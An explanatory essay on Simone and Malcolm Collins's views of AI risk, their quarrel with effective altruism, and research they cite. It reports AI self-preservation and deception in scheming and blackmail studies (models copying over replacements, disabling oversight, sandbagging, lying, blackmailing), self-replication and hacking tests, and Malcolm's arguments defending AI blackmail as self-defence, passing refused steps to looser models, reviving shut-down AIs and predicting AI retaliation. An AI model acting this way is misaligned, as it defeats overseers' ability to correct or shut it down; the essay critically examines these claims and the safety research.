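# Simone and Malcolm Collins on AI Risk, Alignment and the Human Future

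## Who are Simone and Malcolm Collins, and why did they break with effective altruism over AI?

Simone and Malcolm Collins are a married American couple who write books, run businesses and campaign for higher birth rates. Since 2023 they have also hosted a podcast, Based Camp, where they often discuss artificial intelligence. They expect very capable AI soon but don't expect it to kill everyone, and they think much of the philanthropic money spent on preventing that is wasted. A large share of that money comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find out how to do the most good. Malcolm used to consider himself a member.

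Malcolm studied neuroscience at St Andrews, earned an MBA at Stanford and then worked in venture capital, for a time in South Korea. Simone studied at George Washington University and Cambridge, worked in marketing, and later ran Dialog, an invitation-only club that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. Together they manage a travel agency and have written the five books of the *Pragmatist's Guide* series. The one on governance briefly made the *Wall Street Journal* bestseller list in 2023. Simone ran for the Pennsylvania House of Representatives as a Republican in 2024 and lost.

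The Collinses are known mainly for pronatalism, the view that low birth rates are a serious problem and that people should get help or encouragement to have more children. In *Malcolm Collins*, a three-hour From the New World interview, the host introduces Malcolm as co-founder, with Simone, of Pronatalist.org and the Collins Institute, their education project. The couple fear that low fertility will break economies and extinguish whole cultures, and they promote IVF and genetic screening of embryos as part of the solution. Critics call this eugenics, a charge the Collinses reject. They blame falling birth rates largely on what they call the "urban monoculture", the broadly progressive culture that in their view dominates cities and institutions and fails to reproduce itself. In *Based Camp*, they describe it as roughly what other people call woke.

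### The podcast as a source

*Based Camp* has 778 episodes, about 640 hours in total, and adds new ones almost daily. Simone and Malcolm Collins spend as much time on sex, politics and religion as on AI, and they mix the subjects. In one episode they ask whether religion could solve AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend), and present a pact between humans and machines called the Covenant of the Sons of Man. They talk without a script, and the software-generated transcripts contain errors. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, appears as "philanthropic", and Hard EA, the couple's own alternative to effective altruism, appears as "hearty yay".

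Tone is a bigger problem than spelling. In an episode on AI agents that resort to blackmail, the Collinses spend several minutes insulting people they disagree with, and Malcolm urges the blogger Scott Alexander to join the pro-AI side because "the AI already has a hit list". No such list is known to exist, but Malcolm is serious about the underlying advice that people should ally with AIs and stop threatening them, and he argues for it at length elsewhere.

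Malcolm also narrows his big claims when questioned. In *Understanding The Morality of the Elite Technocrat*, the Collinses spend over an hour on the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell, and near the end Malcolm says that his own software's prompts can override almost any control an AI company puts in place. When Simone asks if he is sure, he explains that he means the filters on sexual content, and he should be held to that narrower claim.

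### The case they reject

The standard case for AI risk has four steps, often illustrated with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a machine could become brilliant and still care only about paperclips. The second is instrumental convergence. The machine has reason to gather metal, money and computing power, because they let it make more paperclips, and to avoid being switched off, because it would then make none. A machine built to prove theorems or earn stock-market returns would have the same reasons. The third is fast takeoff, which the Collinses call "fooming". An AI that can improve its own design gets better at improving it, and may far surpass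 human ability before anyone notices that its goal was wrong. The fourth is the conclusion that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares draw in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train their models and cannot write the goals in by hand, a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost surely end up with goals that leave no room for people, and would kill everyone by using up what they need to live.

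Orthogonality is a claim only about what is possible. To predict that AIs will have alien goals, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that training will produce them, and the Collinses reject this. Malcolm complains that Yudkowsky still worries about AIs he imagined in the 1990s. The AIs people have built are large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of human text to predict what comes next, and Malcolm thinks they reason and misbehave much as humans do. He also predicts that capable AIs will come to share similar values, an idea he calls utility convergence. If he is right, a good deal of alignment research addresses the wrong kind of AI, and the complaint about how effective altruists spend their AI money depends largely on that.

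### From "long-time EA" to Hard EA

The quarrel began as concern for the movement's future. In a profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Malcolm Collins called himself "a long-time EA" and said a student had talked him into posting. He wanted to rebuild the education system and stop EA from dying out. He argued that EA attracts people who tend to have few children and that its ideas lead them to have even fewer, so the temperament the movement depends on would become rarer. This holds only if parents pass that temperament to their children strongly enough for recruits to run short. Any such effect would take a long time to show, because EA only took its name in 2011 and has grown by persuading students and young professionals.

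Hard EA, which the couple run through their foundation and advertise at HardEA.org, is much less friendly. In the Askell episode, Simone says Malcolm created it to separate goodness as signalling from "actual goodness", a phrase Malcolm supplies to finish her sentence. The episode's closing song, which works as a manifesto, says effective altruists have given in to everything they once hated, now that the monoculture has broken their integrity. It also says they avoid the subject of collapsing fertility and fear the word "dysgenic", which refers to the idea that a population's inherited traits get worse when people with valued traits have fewer children. The song calls their AI safety work "a shiny show" that burns money without a plan.

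Malcolm's own remedies for low fertility rely on technology. In the same episode, he reads out a tweet in which Askell finds it bizarre that techno-utopians respond to falling birth rates by proposing a return to the 1950s. He replies that he and Simone have funded work to extend the years in which people can have children, that they promote artificial wombs, and that they have built an AI that lets their children's stuffed animals talk.

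The charge of signalling does not fit parts of EA well. GiveWell, the charity evaluator closest to the movement, estimates that a $5,000 donation to the Malaria Consortium could save a life, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023). Such donations do win status among effective altruists, but that status depends on how many lives the donations are estimated to save, which is roughly what the founders hoped for.

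Simone herself gives evidence that pronatalism is hardly taboo in EA. About eighteen minutes into the Askell episode, she remarks that William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, is "famously" pronatalist and argues the point in a big section of his book *What We Owe the Future*. A commenter in the forum thread *Tyler Cowen on effective altruism December 2022* had asked many people who work on AI safety why they pay birth rates so little attention. According to the commenter, they answered that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, will arrive before fertility trends matter. That reason is open to dispute, but it has little to do with the cowardice the song alleges. The Collinses also expect powerful AI soon, so they have to explain why birth rates will still count once it is here.

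The complaint about AI safety money is harder to settle because it depends heavily on whether utility convergence is true. EA's priorities have been changing anyway. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill urges the movement to expand well beyond traditional AI safety and work on the welfare and character of AI systems, their ability to persuade, and the danger that a few people end up with most of the power. This agenda is quite different from Hard EA's, but it also covers much more than a single idea about AI.

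### Amanda Askell and Cecil the lion

The Collinses give their full critique in the episode on Askell. She leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic and is the main author of its constitution, in which the company sets out how Claude should behave and why. She comes from EA circles and was once married to MacAskill. The Collinses base their critique on a 2015 Quartz article published after an American hunter killed Cecil, a celebrated lion in Zimbabwe.

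The argument, as they read it aloud, is that lions kill many animals and a lion's life counts for no more than a zebra's, so killing a lion may save more lives than it ends, though it would be better to move predators somewhere they can live well without hunting. The complication is that if hunger, parasites and disease make the lives of prey animals worse than death, killing the lion prolongs their suffering, and the animal activist has to consider killing the prey as well.

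Malcolm says a normal person who got that far would go back and question the premise that suffering is bad in itself. He argues that we feel pain and pleasure as we do because those responses led our ancestors to have more surviving offspring. Someone who makes them the measure of all value is therefore pursuing a goal that evolution happened to install, much as the paperclip machine pursues the goal it was given. He grants that he would hate being tortured, but he doesn't think this is evidence about what matters.

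Philosophers call this kind of argument evolutionary debunking, and they take it seriously. But it also applies to the Collinses' own values. Natural selection explains the wish for descendants at least as well as it explains the dislike of pain, yet the Collinses keep judging other people's ethics by survival. Simone says that those who see the world through impractical lenses "just die out". That may be so, but a view can be true even if the people who hold it leave few descendants. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer ran a debunking argument in the opposite direction. They argued that selection readily accounts for favouring oneself and one's kin but has much more trouble accounting for impartial concern for strangers, so debunking weakens the case for impartial concern less. Singer wrote the essay on famine that, according to Quillette, set MacAskill on the path to EA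 at eighteen.

Malcolm's account in the episode is only partly accurate. He gets Askell's career broadly right, including her earlier job on OpenAI's policy team. He presents the Quartz article as hers and only much later mentions that she wrote it with MacAskill. He tells Simone that the article calls for sterilizing predators and euthanizing gazelles, but neither proposal appears in the passages they read out, and the couple list such measures in their show notes as "logical extensions". He credits "her ethics team" with the Anthropic study in which AI models blackmailed an executive, but Aengus Lynch and colleagues wrote it, and Askell is not among them. He says she ranks AI sentience somewhere between a chair and a plant, whereas the constitution treats the moral status of AI models as a serious open question.

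The episode also weakens his main accusation, that Askell and MacAskill ask rhetorical questions and never follow them up. Malcolm says MacAskill never looked into why wives take their husbands' names, but more than ten minutes later, in a passage recorded afterwards, he concedes that MacAskill did go into the legal history. Askell, accused of never examining her premises, wrote her doctoral thesis on whether some very basic principles for comparing better and worse worlds hold up when the worlds are infinite. And the Quartz article makes a conditional argument about what animal activists should accept, given what they already believe.

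The link to AI is the weakest part. Malcolm spends an hour on an old article about lions because, he says, it matters who controls AI ethics, and he imagines drones patrolling the savanna with fake meat and painkillers. Yet he also reads out, without comment, a statement in which Askell calls her political views a possible source of bias and says it would be inappropriate to train models to adopt them. Simone volunteers that Anthropic's team has been more responsive than any other AI company's to the Collinses' friends who work on AI ethics.

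The Collinses have a better point about insularity, though their evidence is a single dinner. Simone recalls that when alignment was first becoming a big topic, they hosted several alignment researchers in New York along with a woman who led a community of female AI programmers. The woman had never heard of alignment, and none of the researchers had heard of her. By the end of the episode, Malcolm has softened. He describes Askell and MacAskill as "much closer to our team" than the institutional elite, and thinks only missing information separates the two sides.

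### A failed application and a product

The couple also sought AI safety funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives money, mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to projects on threats to humanity's survival. In the blackmail episode, they say that someone at the fund asked Malcolm what safety protocols he would use. He replied that he would use them only if he got the grant, because otherwise he wanted to rush the work out. He did not get it. Simone attributes the rejection to their not living in the right group house in Berkeley. This is only their side of the story, but even by their account, a safety funder had an obvious reason to say no.

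The work was connected to RFAB (Reality Fabricator), their AI product for interactive stories and characters, which Malcolm plans to extend to autonomous agents. These agents run in a loop in which the model's output includes a command, such as to search the web or make a phone call, and the software carries it out, feeds back the result and runs the model again. Malcolm wants the agents to have personalities and interests, to read Reddit and post on message boards on their own initiative, and eventually to take jobs. When one model refuses a step on safety grounds, the software is meant to pass that step to another model with looser limits. Malcolm says the fund would never have approved of this.

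So the Collinses have a commercial interest in how dangerous autonomous AI is thought to be, and particularly in the view that safety limits do little good. The same is true, on a far larger scale, of the companies whose safety research they discuss. This is a reason to check the evidence wherever a conclusion suits the Collinses' product, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. Malcolm plans one precaution, which is to release the agents only to the Based Camp community at first so that he can see what people do with them.

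## Why do they expect AIs to share human values?

The Collinses give two arguments for expecting AIs to share human values, and they often don't distinguish between them. The first is that any mind that can revise its own goals will, as it gets smarter, end up with the same goals as other such minds. The second is that LLMs will turn out like people because they learn from human writing and may work somewhat like brains. Only the first argument would cover a paperclip machine that had never processed any human writing.

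### Minds that can revise their goals

In May 2023, the Collinses devoted an episode to the religion an AI might create. They speculated that an advanced AI could develop "sapience", by which they mean the ability to question and change its own objectives, and that very different sapient minds might then come to see the world alike. That September, in an episode calling for faster AI development, they said advanced AI is more likely to share human values because it converges on "a universal utility function". A utility function ranks outcomes from better to worse, so they are claiming that all sufficiently capable minds will rank outcomes in much the same way. Malcolm has also argued about AI safety with Yudkowsky in person, as the couple recount in *Malcolm got in a heated argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky at a party*.

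For Malcolm's argument to work, a mind needs some reason to change its goals that doesn't come from the goals it already has. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could rewrite that goal. It would judge any change by how many paperclips would result. A version of itself with nobler aims would make fewer, so it would leave the goal alone. Some philosophers believe that reasons independent of a mind's existing goals do exist, because they think there are moral facts and that anyone who understood them would act on them. Many others doubt it. Malcolm could reply that real AIs have many conflicting aims, and that such a mind will change as it sorts them out. That seems right to a point, but where it ends up may well depend on the aims it started with.

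Even if all capable minds arrived at the same goal, it might not be ours. Malcolm himself thinks our dislike of pain is an accident of evolution that a clear thinker should see past. A superintelligence that agreed with him would have one less reason to avoid hurting people.

There is some evidence of convergence among today's models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked LLMs to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single consistent ranking. They fitted surprisingly well, and better in larger models. More capable models also had more similar rankings, which the paper, like the Collinses, calls utility convergence. But these models had learned from much the same text, so the result doesn't show whether intelligence or shared training made their rankings similar. Not all the shared preferences were reassuring, since some models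 valued themselves above people. The researchers could also shift a model's preferences towards those of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios, which counts against the idea that every mind ends up with the same values.

The couple also look for evidence in space. In the episode *Hard Mathematical Proof AI Won't Kill Us*, they discuss what they call the "inverse grabby alien hypothesis". *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* explains the original "grabby aliens" model, in which the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations expand rapidly through space, but are so rare and young that the light from their expansion hasn't reached us yet. The Collinses argue that if AIs commonly killed their makers and then spread across the galaxy, one from an older civilization should have reached us by now. Since none has, they conclude that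 lethal AI must be rare.

This is much weaker than a proof. If such an AI had reached Earth long ago, nobody would be here to notice, so every observer will find that none has arrived, however common such AIs are elsewhere. Hanson's model also explains the empty sky without assuming anything about whether AIs are kind. An AI that killed its makers and stayed at home would leave nothing for us to see.

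### Predictors trained on human text

Malcolm Collins likes Simone's remark that people discovered AI more than they coded it, because engineers fed an enormous amount of information into fairly simple algorithms and intelligence emerged. Sceptics object that an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Malcolm answers that the brain may be doing something similar.

He bases this on predictive coding, a prominent neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. He cites a 2021 study by Goldstein and colleagues, who found that listeners' brains predict the next word hundreds of milliseconds before they hear it. He also cites Schrimpf and colleagues, who used language models to predict nearly all the variation, apart from measurement noise, in people's neural responses to sentences. He adds that engineers often end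 up copying nature, as when they gave planes wings.

This is decent evidence that LLMs and brains handle language in partly similar ways, but much weaker evidence about their goals. Two systems can develop similar mechanisms because they solve the same problem, without having similar goals. A brain's predictions serve a body that has to eat, keep warm and avoid injury, and an LLM has no such body. Malcolm accepts this difference and even admires it. In the episode on blackmail, he says that AI lacks our "biological drives towards pleasure" and acts on learned patterns and "the goals it is given", which is close to what a believer in orthogonality would say.

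When Simone suggests that intelligence is prosocial in general, Malcolm disagrees. He thinks a mind that learned from prosocial material will always drift back towards prosocial behaviour, whereas a model trained only on posts from the forum 4chan would be a troll all the time. If he is right, intelligence alone doesn't make an AI kind, and the case for optimism depends mostly on training.

Human text is only part of that training, however. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI built a helpful assistant in early 2022. The company first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written as examples of what a good assistant does. It then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses by how well they followed guidelines, and used the rankings for further training. So when Malcolm finds in his own long chats that LLMs "just want to be useful", he is partly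 seeing a character that companies worked to produce. The material for that character came from human writing, which also contains material for much nastier ones.

### What models did when they faced replacement

Malcolm's favourite evidence that AIs think like people comes from experiments in which AIs behaved badly. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published its scheming evaluations in December 2024. In the main example Malcolm reads out, the testers gave a model the goal of spreading renewable energy and told it nothing else mattered. They then asked it to work through some files, which included a memo in which managers planned to replace it with a model that put profits first, and information on how to reach the new model's server.

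The model issued a command to copy itself over its replacement. When a manager asked what had happened, it pretended to be the new model. In other tests, models switched off oversight software, or deliberately made arithmetic mistakes because they had read in a document that scoring above 50% would lead to training that removed the skill.

By Malcolm's account, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus confessed about 80% of the time when questioned, and OpenAI's o1 less than 20%. When the testers didn't insist that nothing but the goal mattered, the models still schemed, but only about 1% of the time. The tests measured only what the models would attempt, and didn't establish that one could really copy itself out of a company's computers.

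Malcolm thinks the testers baited the models. He says the same about a test in which a model had to beat a far stronger chess program and hacked the game instead. He compares the testers to a parent who sends a child to clean their room and then asks why they stopped mowing the lawn. He also notices that the goals Apollo assigned were mostly good, such as fair justice or ethical supply chains, and that the managers were the villains, so a decent employee might have resisted too. He suspects that a model with a wicked goal couldn't have kept pursuing it at scale.

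That is a reasonable prediction to test, but one of Malcolm's own examples goes against it. Testers gave a model the goal of flagging as many inappropriate posts as it could, and its company, which favoured free speech, planned to shut it down. The model reasoned that it had to counteract the plan. Malcolm calls this "genuinely evil behavior" and blames progressive ideology. A simpler explanation is that the model pursued whatever goal the testers gave it.

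*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), Anthropic's blackmail study, put models under more pressure. Each model controlled an email account at a fictional company and, in the main version, had the goal of serving American interests. It could learn from the emails that an executive was going to replace it at five o'clock that day and was having an affair. Nobody suggested using the affair for blackmail. In a different scenario, a model could cancel an alarm that would have saved a trapped executive's life.

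The researchers also varied the reasons a model had to misbehave. In one version the replacement had exactly the same goal as the old model and simply performed better. In another, the model learned that nobody would shut it down or restrict it, but the company no longer shared its goal, and a supposed rival asked it for confidential documents. The Collinses read out these rates:

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement with the same goal | Leaked documents: conflicting goals, no threat |
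|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | not given | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 66% | 73% |

Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, so these figures don't show how often an AI blackmails people in ordinary office work. But Malcolm reports that models were less likely to harm the executive when they thought they were in a test, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as play-acting.

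Simone responds to each scenario by asking what you would do in the AI's place. She and Malcolm see the model's behaviour as self-defence. In their view, it thinks someone is about to kill it and fights back, in Malcolm's words, "for the exact reason a human would". Lynch and colleagues compare the models to an insider threat, a trusted employee who turns against the company, and conclude that current safety training doesn't reliably prevent this behaviour.

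The models that leaked documents did so to serve their assigned goal. They faced no threat, so self-defence can't explain the leaks. Malcolm approves of the leaking, since he wants an AI to betray a company that turns evil. But the models had no proof that the rival's email was genuine, and researchers had picked their goal.

Malcolm's best evidence is the version in which the replacement has the same goal. A machine that cared only about its assigned goal should accept a better successor, yet most of these models resorted to blackmail. He calls this utility convergence rather than instrumental convergence, in which survival is only a means to a goal. The models' written reasoning was less clear-cut. Some doubted that the successor had the same goal, some assumed that shutting them down would be bad for the company because they had been good for it, and others made up a rule that allowed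 self-preservation. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

Malcolm also says that models care more about self-preservation as they get more advanced, and points out that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never blackmailed anyone when its replacement had the same goal. But the even older Claude Sonnet 3.6 leaked documents every time, while Opus 4 did so 57% of the time. These figures don't show models converging steadily on one set of values. Even if they did, convergence on self-preservation at another person's expense would not be reassuring.

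Malcolm and Simone are struck by how human the models' reasoning sounds, and Simone says it reads like her diary. But a system that learned to continue human text would probably sound like that whatever was driving its behaviour. Malcolm insists elsewhere in the episode that neither people nor AIs can see how they make their decisions. If he is right, he shouldn't put much trust in a model's account of its own motives.

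### Does this refute the orthogonality thesis?

Malcolm disputes the claim that AIs will think so differently from us that we won't be able to model them with our own brains. He argues that a token predictor that learned from human data is the furthest thing imaginable from this description, and is even more normal and predictable than the average person.

But Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. To refute it, Malcolm would have to show that there are goals a highly intelligent AI couldn't have. One human-like kind of AI doesn't show that, because other kinds could still have different goals. Bostrom's paper allows for machines with human motives, for instance if engineers copied a human brain.

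LLMs are better evidence against the further claim that real AIs will probably be alien. You can talk to them in ordinary language, and they have a good grasp of what people mean and care about.

But an AI can be very human and still be dangerous, because people lie and make threats for causes they believe in. Malcolm more or less acknowledges this danger. He expects AIs to be good in the way a person trying to improve the world is good, and when Simone remarks that this can be "kind of scary", he agrees.

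### Can an LLM stay malicious?

Malcolm thinks an AI won't be malicious as long as its training data wasn't. He bases this on his hobby of playing role-playing games with AI characters. He needs villains to make the games interesting, but he finds that models play them badly. They keep reminding themselves that they are only being villainous to please the player, and as soon as they stop doing this, they drop the role.

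Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found something quite different in 2025, in an experiment that Evans explains in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a model to answer requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws, and then asked it neutral questions unrelated to programming. Asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it replied that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. A model trained on secure code showed no such change, and a model whose users had asked for insecure code and given a reason mostly didn't either. So the change seems to have depended on the model giving users insecure code deceptively, rather than on the flaws alone. According to the paper's abstract, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the effect appeared in a range of models, which also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

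Malcolm's condition about training data technically still holds, because the added examples were malicious. His claim that models always drift back towards being prosocial looks much weaker. Evans stresses in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the change takes only a small amount of extra training on a very narrow set of examples. The ordinary human writing the model had already learned from didn't prevent it.

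In the blackmail episode, Malcolm mentions this link between bad code and bad morals and calls it very good for AI safety. If bad traits occur together, perhaps good ones do too. Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, takes this idea seriously. In a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview from the summer of 2026, Qureshi (2026) calls it a "tantalising possibility" that good behaviour might generalize as well.

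Yudkowsky and Soares also count the result as slightly good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for their book, they accept that the correlation may make relatively weak AIs more useful than they had expected. They give two reasons why it won't help much with a superintelligence. One is that what a model has learned to treat as "goodness" probably differs slightly from real goodness. For example, it might give too much weight to what is socially acceptable. They mention a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to gut a fish because it wasn't "appropriate or ethical". A small error like that could matter enormously if a very powerful AI pursued its version of goodness to the limit.

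Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. They say ChatGPT will tell you that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then do so itself. An LLM can play many characters, and they think the machinery that chooses between those characters is what matters. They also think nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably pursues one particular concept, especially as it gets smarter and meets situations unlike any in its training.

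Malcolm can fairly object that the first reason can't be tested on current models. The second is easier to check, and the blackmail study supports it. In the example the Collinses enjoy most, Claude lists its options before it acts. It notes that revealing the affair could be cruel to the executive's wife, and that a professional conversation would keep "the moral high ground". It then sends the executive a veiled threat with a seven-minute deadline.

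## Would many AIs be safer than one, and should AI be slowed down?

The Collinses think AI poses risks. Malcolm worries most about a fairly dumb AI that keeps copying itself. In an episode about AIs that scheme and lie, he imagines such copies spreading until people can barely use the internet or run their power plants. He calls this the "clogged artery apocalypse". He thinks it would at least prevent the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears, because nobody could run one on broken infrastructure.

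He expects the most advanced models not to do this, since a ruined internet would get in the way of their own goals. Weaker models might do it anyway. They might also fall for the arguments of an antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to have children, and try to kill everyone.

### Can AIs copy themselves?

Malcolm relies on *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two freely downloadable models the tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate themselves on it. In ten trials each, Meta's Llama 3.1 made a working copy of itself five times and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so nine times. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the AI shut down the program it was running on because it had identified a possible conflict.

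Malcolm reads out the paper's warning that AIs can use copying to avoid shutdown. But in that test, the researchers had added code that detected a shutdown signal and told the AI to copy itself first. The study shows that the models could follow such an order, but gives little evidence about whether they would ever want to copy themselves. The task was also fairly easy, because in the main trials the models made their copies on the same powerful machine, with all the files they needed at hand. They didn't have to break in anywhere or pay for hardware. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, points out that earlier evaluations had tested only separate parts of self-replication.

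In a later test, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to hack a second computer and set up a working AI there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both installed a copy of an open Qwen model because they have no access to their own files. A small Qwen model did copy itself, in 33% of runs. In a separate trial, after a single instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours.

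The researchers had built one easily exploited flaw into each target, left out the usual defences and told the model where to look. Each target also needed a graphics processor big enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle in practice. This undermines the clogging scenario, because the copies would run out of machines to run on long before they filled the internet. Malcolm also doesn't explain how they would get from there to the power plants. Still, even an unintelligent program can cause disruption. In 1988, the Morris worm severely slowed thousands of computers because it kept reinfecting them.

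It is less clear whether AIs would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw success rates on its self-replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that over half the models they tested did try when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of computers.

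These tests give little support to Malcolm's distinction between sensible strong models and reckless weak ones. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for self-replication, reports that more capable models tend to get further. On the first target in the break-in tests, the larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time, while Opus 4.6, the best copier, refused only 10% of the time. The prompts often presented the task as a security exercise, so agreeing to it wasn't necessarily reckless. But Malcolm's argument depends on strong models holding back, and these mostly didn't.

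### Filling the space first

Malcolm proposes that well-meaning AIs spread through the network first and use up the spare computing power that a harmful AI would need, much as healthy bacteria crowd out dangerous ones. Ideally, these models would be unable to build power stations or data centres, so that they wouldn't grow into a bigger threat. More advanced AIs would then guard "most corners" of the internet. The copies would need something like an immune system to spot harmful versions, and would have to stay faithful to the original as they multiplied. Malcolm says this is "definitely doable" but doesn't say how.

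The first step looks much like the problem it is meant to prevent. Even well-meaning copies would fill the internet and use computing power that belongs to somebody. Copies that stopped at a limit would lose ground to any that didn't, so even small copying errors could end up favouring copies that kept spreading.

People would also disagree about which AIs are well-meaning. Malcolm thinks it matters a great deal that they have few progressive ideas about diversity. A progressive would choose differently, and so would a government. If the first AI to spread keeps the network, everyone with a cause has a reason to release one early.

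The guards could themselves be converted to another ideology. Malcolm says an antinatalist's arguments won't work on advanced models, but in the same episode he says that weaker LLMs have already converted stronger ones to their ideology. He wants to use this by training "preacher" LLMs in Techno-Puritanism, the religion he and Simone are devising. If his preachers can convert the guards, someone else's LLMs probably can too.

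### The Covenant of the Sons of Man

The Covenant is meant to give all these AIs a reason to cooperate. In the blackmail episode, Collins and Collins describe it as an alliance of humans and AIs who pledge to protect the autonomy of every intelligence that descends from humanity or its technology. That would include any animals that people make much more intelligent. They reason that an ordinary AI has as much to fear as we do from one AI that improves itself until it can dominate everyone. So members would watch for such an AI and stop it together. Members would also watch for dangerous humans, such as researchers building a harmful AI.

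Members of the alliance would lose its protection if their actions would eventually take away everyone else's autonomy. Malcolm's main example is continuous self-copying. He says at first that anyone who does this, human or AI, needs to be "eradicated". Simone objects that the alliance should just withhold its support, and he settles on "constrained".

The pact would also restrict companies, which could shut down an autonomous AI they had created only if it was actively harming their interests. Malcolm recognizes that AIs would then accumulate, and suggests merging the histories of several into one new model.

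This rule is hard to reconcile with the plan to fill the network first, since the friendly AIs would have to copy themselves on a huge scale. Malcolm could reply that they would stop once they had used up the spare capacity, but then somebody would have to set that limit and check that millions of copies kept to it.

In February 2026, the couple published a tract that offers AIs a religion as a stable identity. This fits Malcolm's view that an AI's identity lies in its memories and history, whichever model is running it, and that AIs misbehave when that identity is threatened. A faith that carried over from one model to the next might make replacement less of a threat. Someone could test this by rerunning the blackmail experiment with a model that had adopted the religion. But if LLMs convert as easily as Malcolm says, they may later abandon it.

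The couple also offer AIs a refuge. Collins and Collins say in *Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?* that by August 2026 an AI that feared shutdown could pay for a service connected to RFAB and send it a regular signal. If the signal stopped, RFAB would start up the AI's backup. In the blackmail episode, Malcolm had said that AIs seeking refuge would have to pledge themselves to the Covenant. That is a weak safeguard, because some of the models in Apollo's tests lied to their managers about what they had done, and a model like that could lie about the pledge. The service would then bring back an AI that its owner had shut down for good reason.

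### Whom would the coalition protect?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. According to Simone, their book says a superintelligence would see other AIs as a threat and try to stop them. Malcolm thinks they miss the implication that a network of AIs would have the same motive to stop any member from taking over.

But AIs can have good reasons to restrain each other without having any reason to protect us. In the nineteenth century, the European powers tried hard to keep one another in check, yet in 1884 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for dividing up Africa, and no Africans took part. For AIs to protect us, we would need to offer them something they couldn't easily get without us, or they would have to care about us for our own sake. Malcolm answers partly that AIs will have human-like values. He also thinks that AIs and genetically enhanced humans will have the same enemies, and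 tells any AI that is listening, "We are each other's only friends." Even if that's true, the alliance may end once those enemies are gone.

Having many AIs could still help. In nature, when one species becomes very common, others often evolve to exploit it, which can stop it from taking over. A rogue AI would probably have a harder time among thousands of capable rivals than alone. But this only works if no AI gets too far ahead before the others react, and if the AIs don't all have the same flaw.

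The other AIs could also become accomplices. Suppose one agent in a large group found a way into another company's computers. The rest might stop it, but if they had similar goals, they might help instead.

The Covenant gives every member a reason to stop a dangerous AI but, as Malcolm describes it, puts nobody in charge of doing so. Even members that wanted to act might each leave the job to the others. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who are often less likely to help a stranger in trouble when others are present.

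Malcolm cites no test of agents that had pledged to follow a pact like this. A small trial on a closed network would be a sensible first step.

### Delay and retaliation

Malcolm says he is "absolutely petrified" of people who want to slow AI down. He thinks we are in a "Twilight state" where LLMs can copy themselves but are sometimes stupid enough to fall for terrible arguments. The longer this lasts, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. He wants to get through it quickly so that more advanced AIs can protect the network.

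But the weak models won't disappear when better ones arrive. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it, and small models keep improving. The small Qwen model that spread across four countries managed to copy itself about as often as GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's newest models, managed to install a larger Qwen. So faster progress ends the dangerous period only if the guards work, and it also gives better models to people who want to cause harm.

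Malcolm's second argument is closer to a warning. He says "very, very seriously" that there will probably be consequences for people who have persistently tried to delay or stop AI projects. In his experience, AIs are as vindictive as humans. He imagines an AI reasoning that its opponents caused deaths every day they held it back, and would probably go on doing harm. He compares this to Roko's basilisk, "but real". Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it.

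Some of this is plainly a joke. In the blackmail episode, Malcolm gives Yudkowsky a 35% chance of "window cancer", his mother's phrase for the way critics of the Russian government tend to fall out of windows. The underlying prediction is serious, but he offers little evidence for it beyond his long chats with LLMs.

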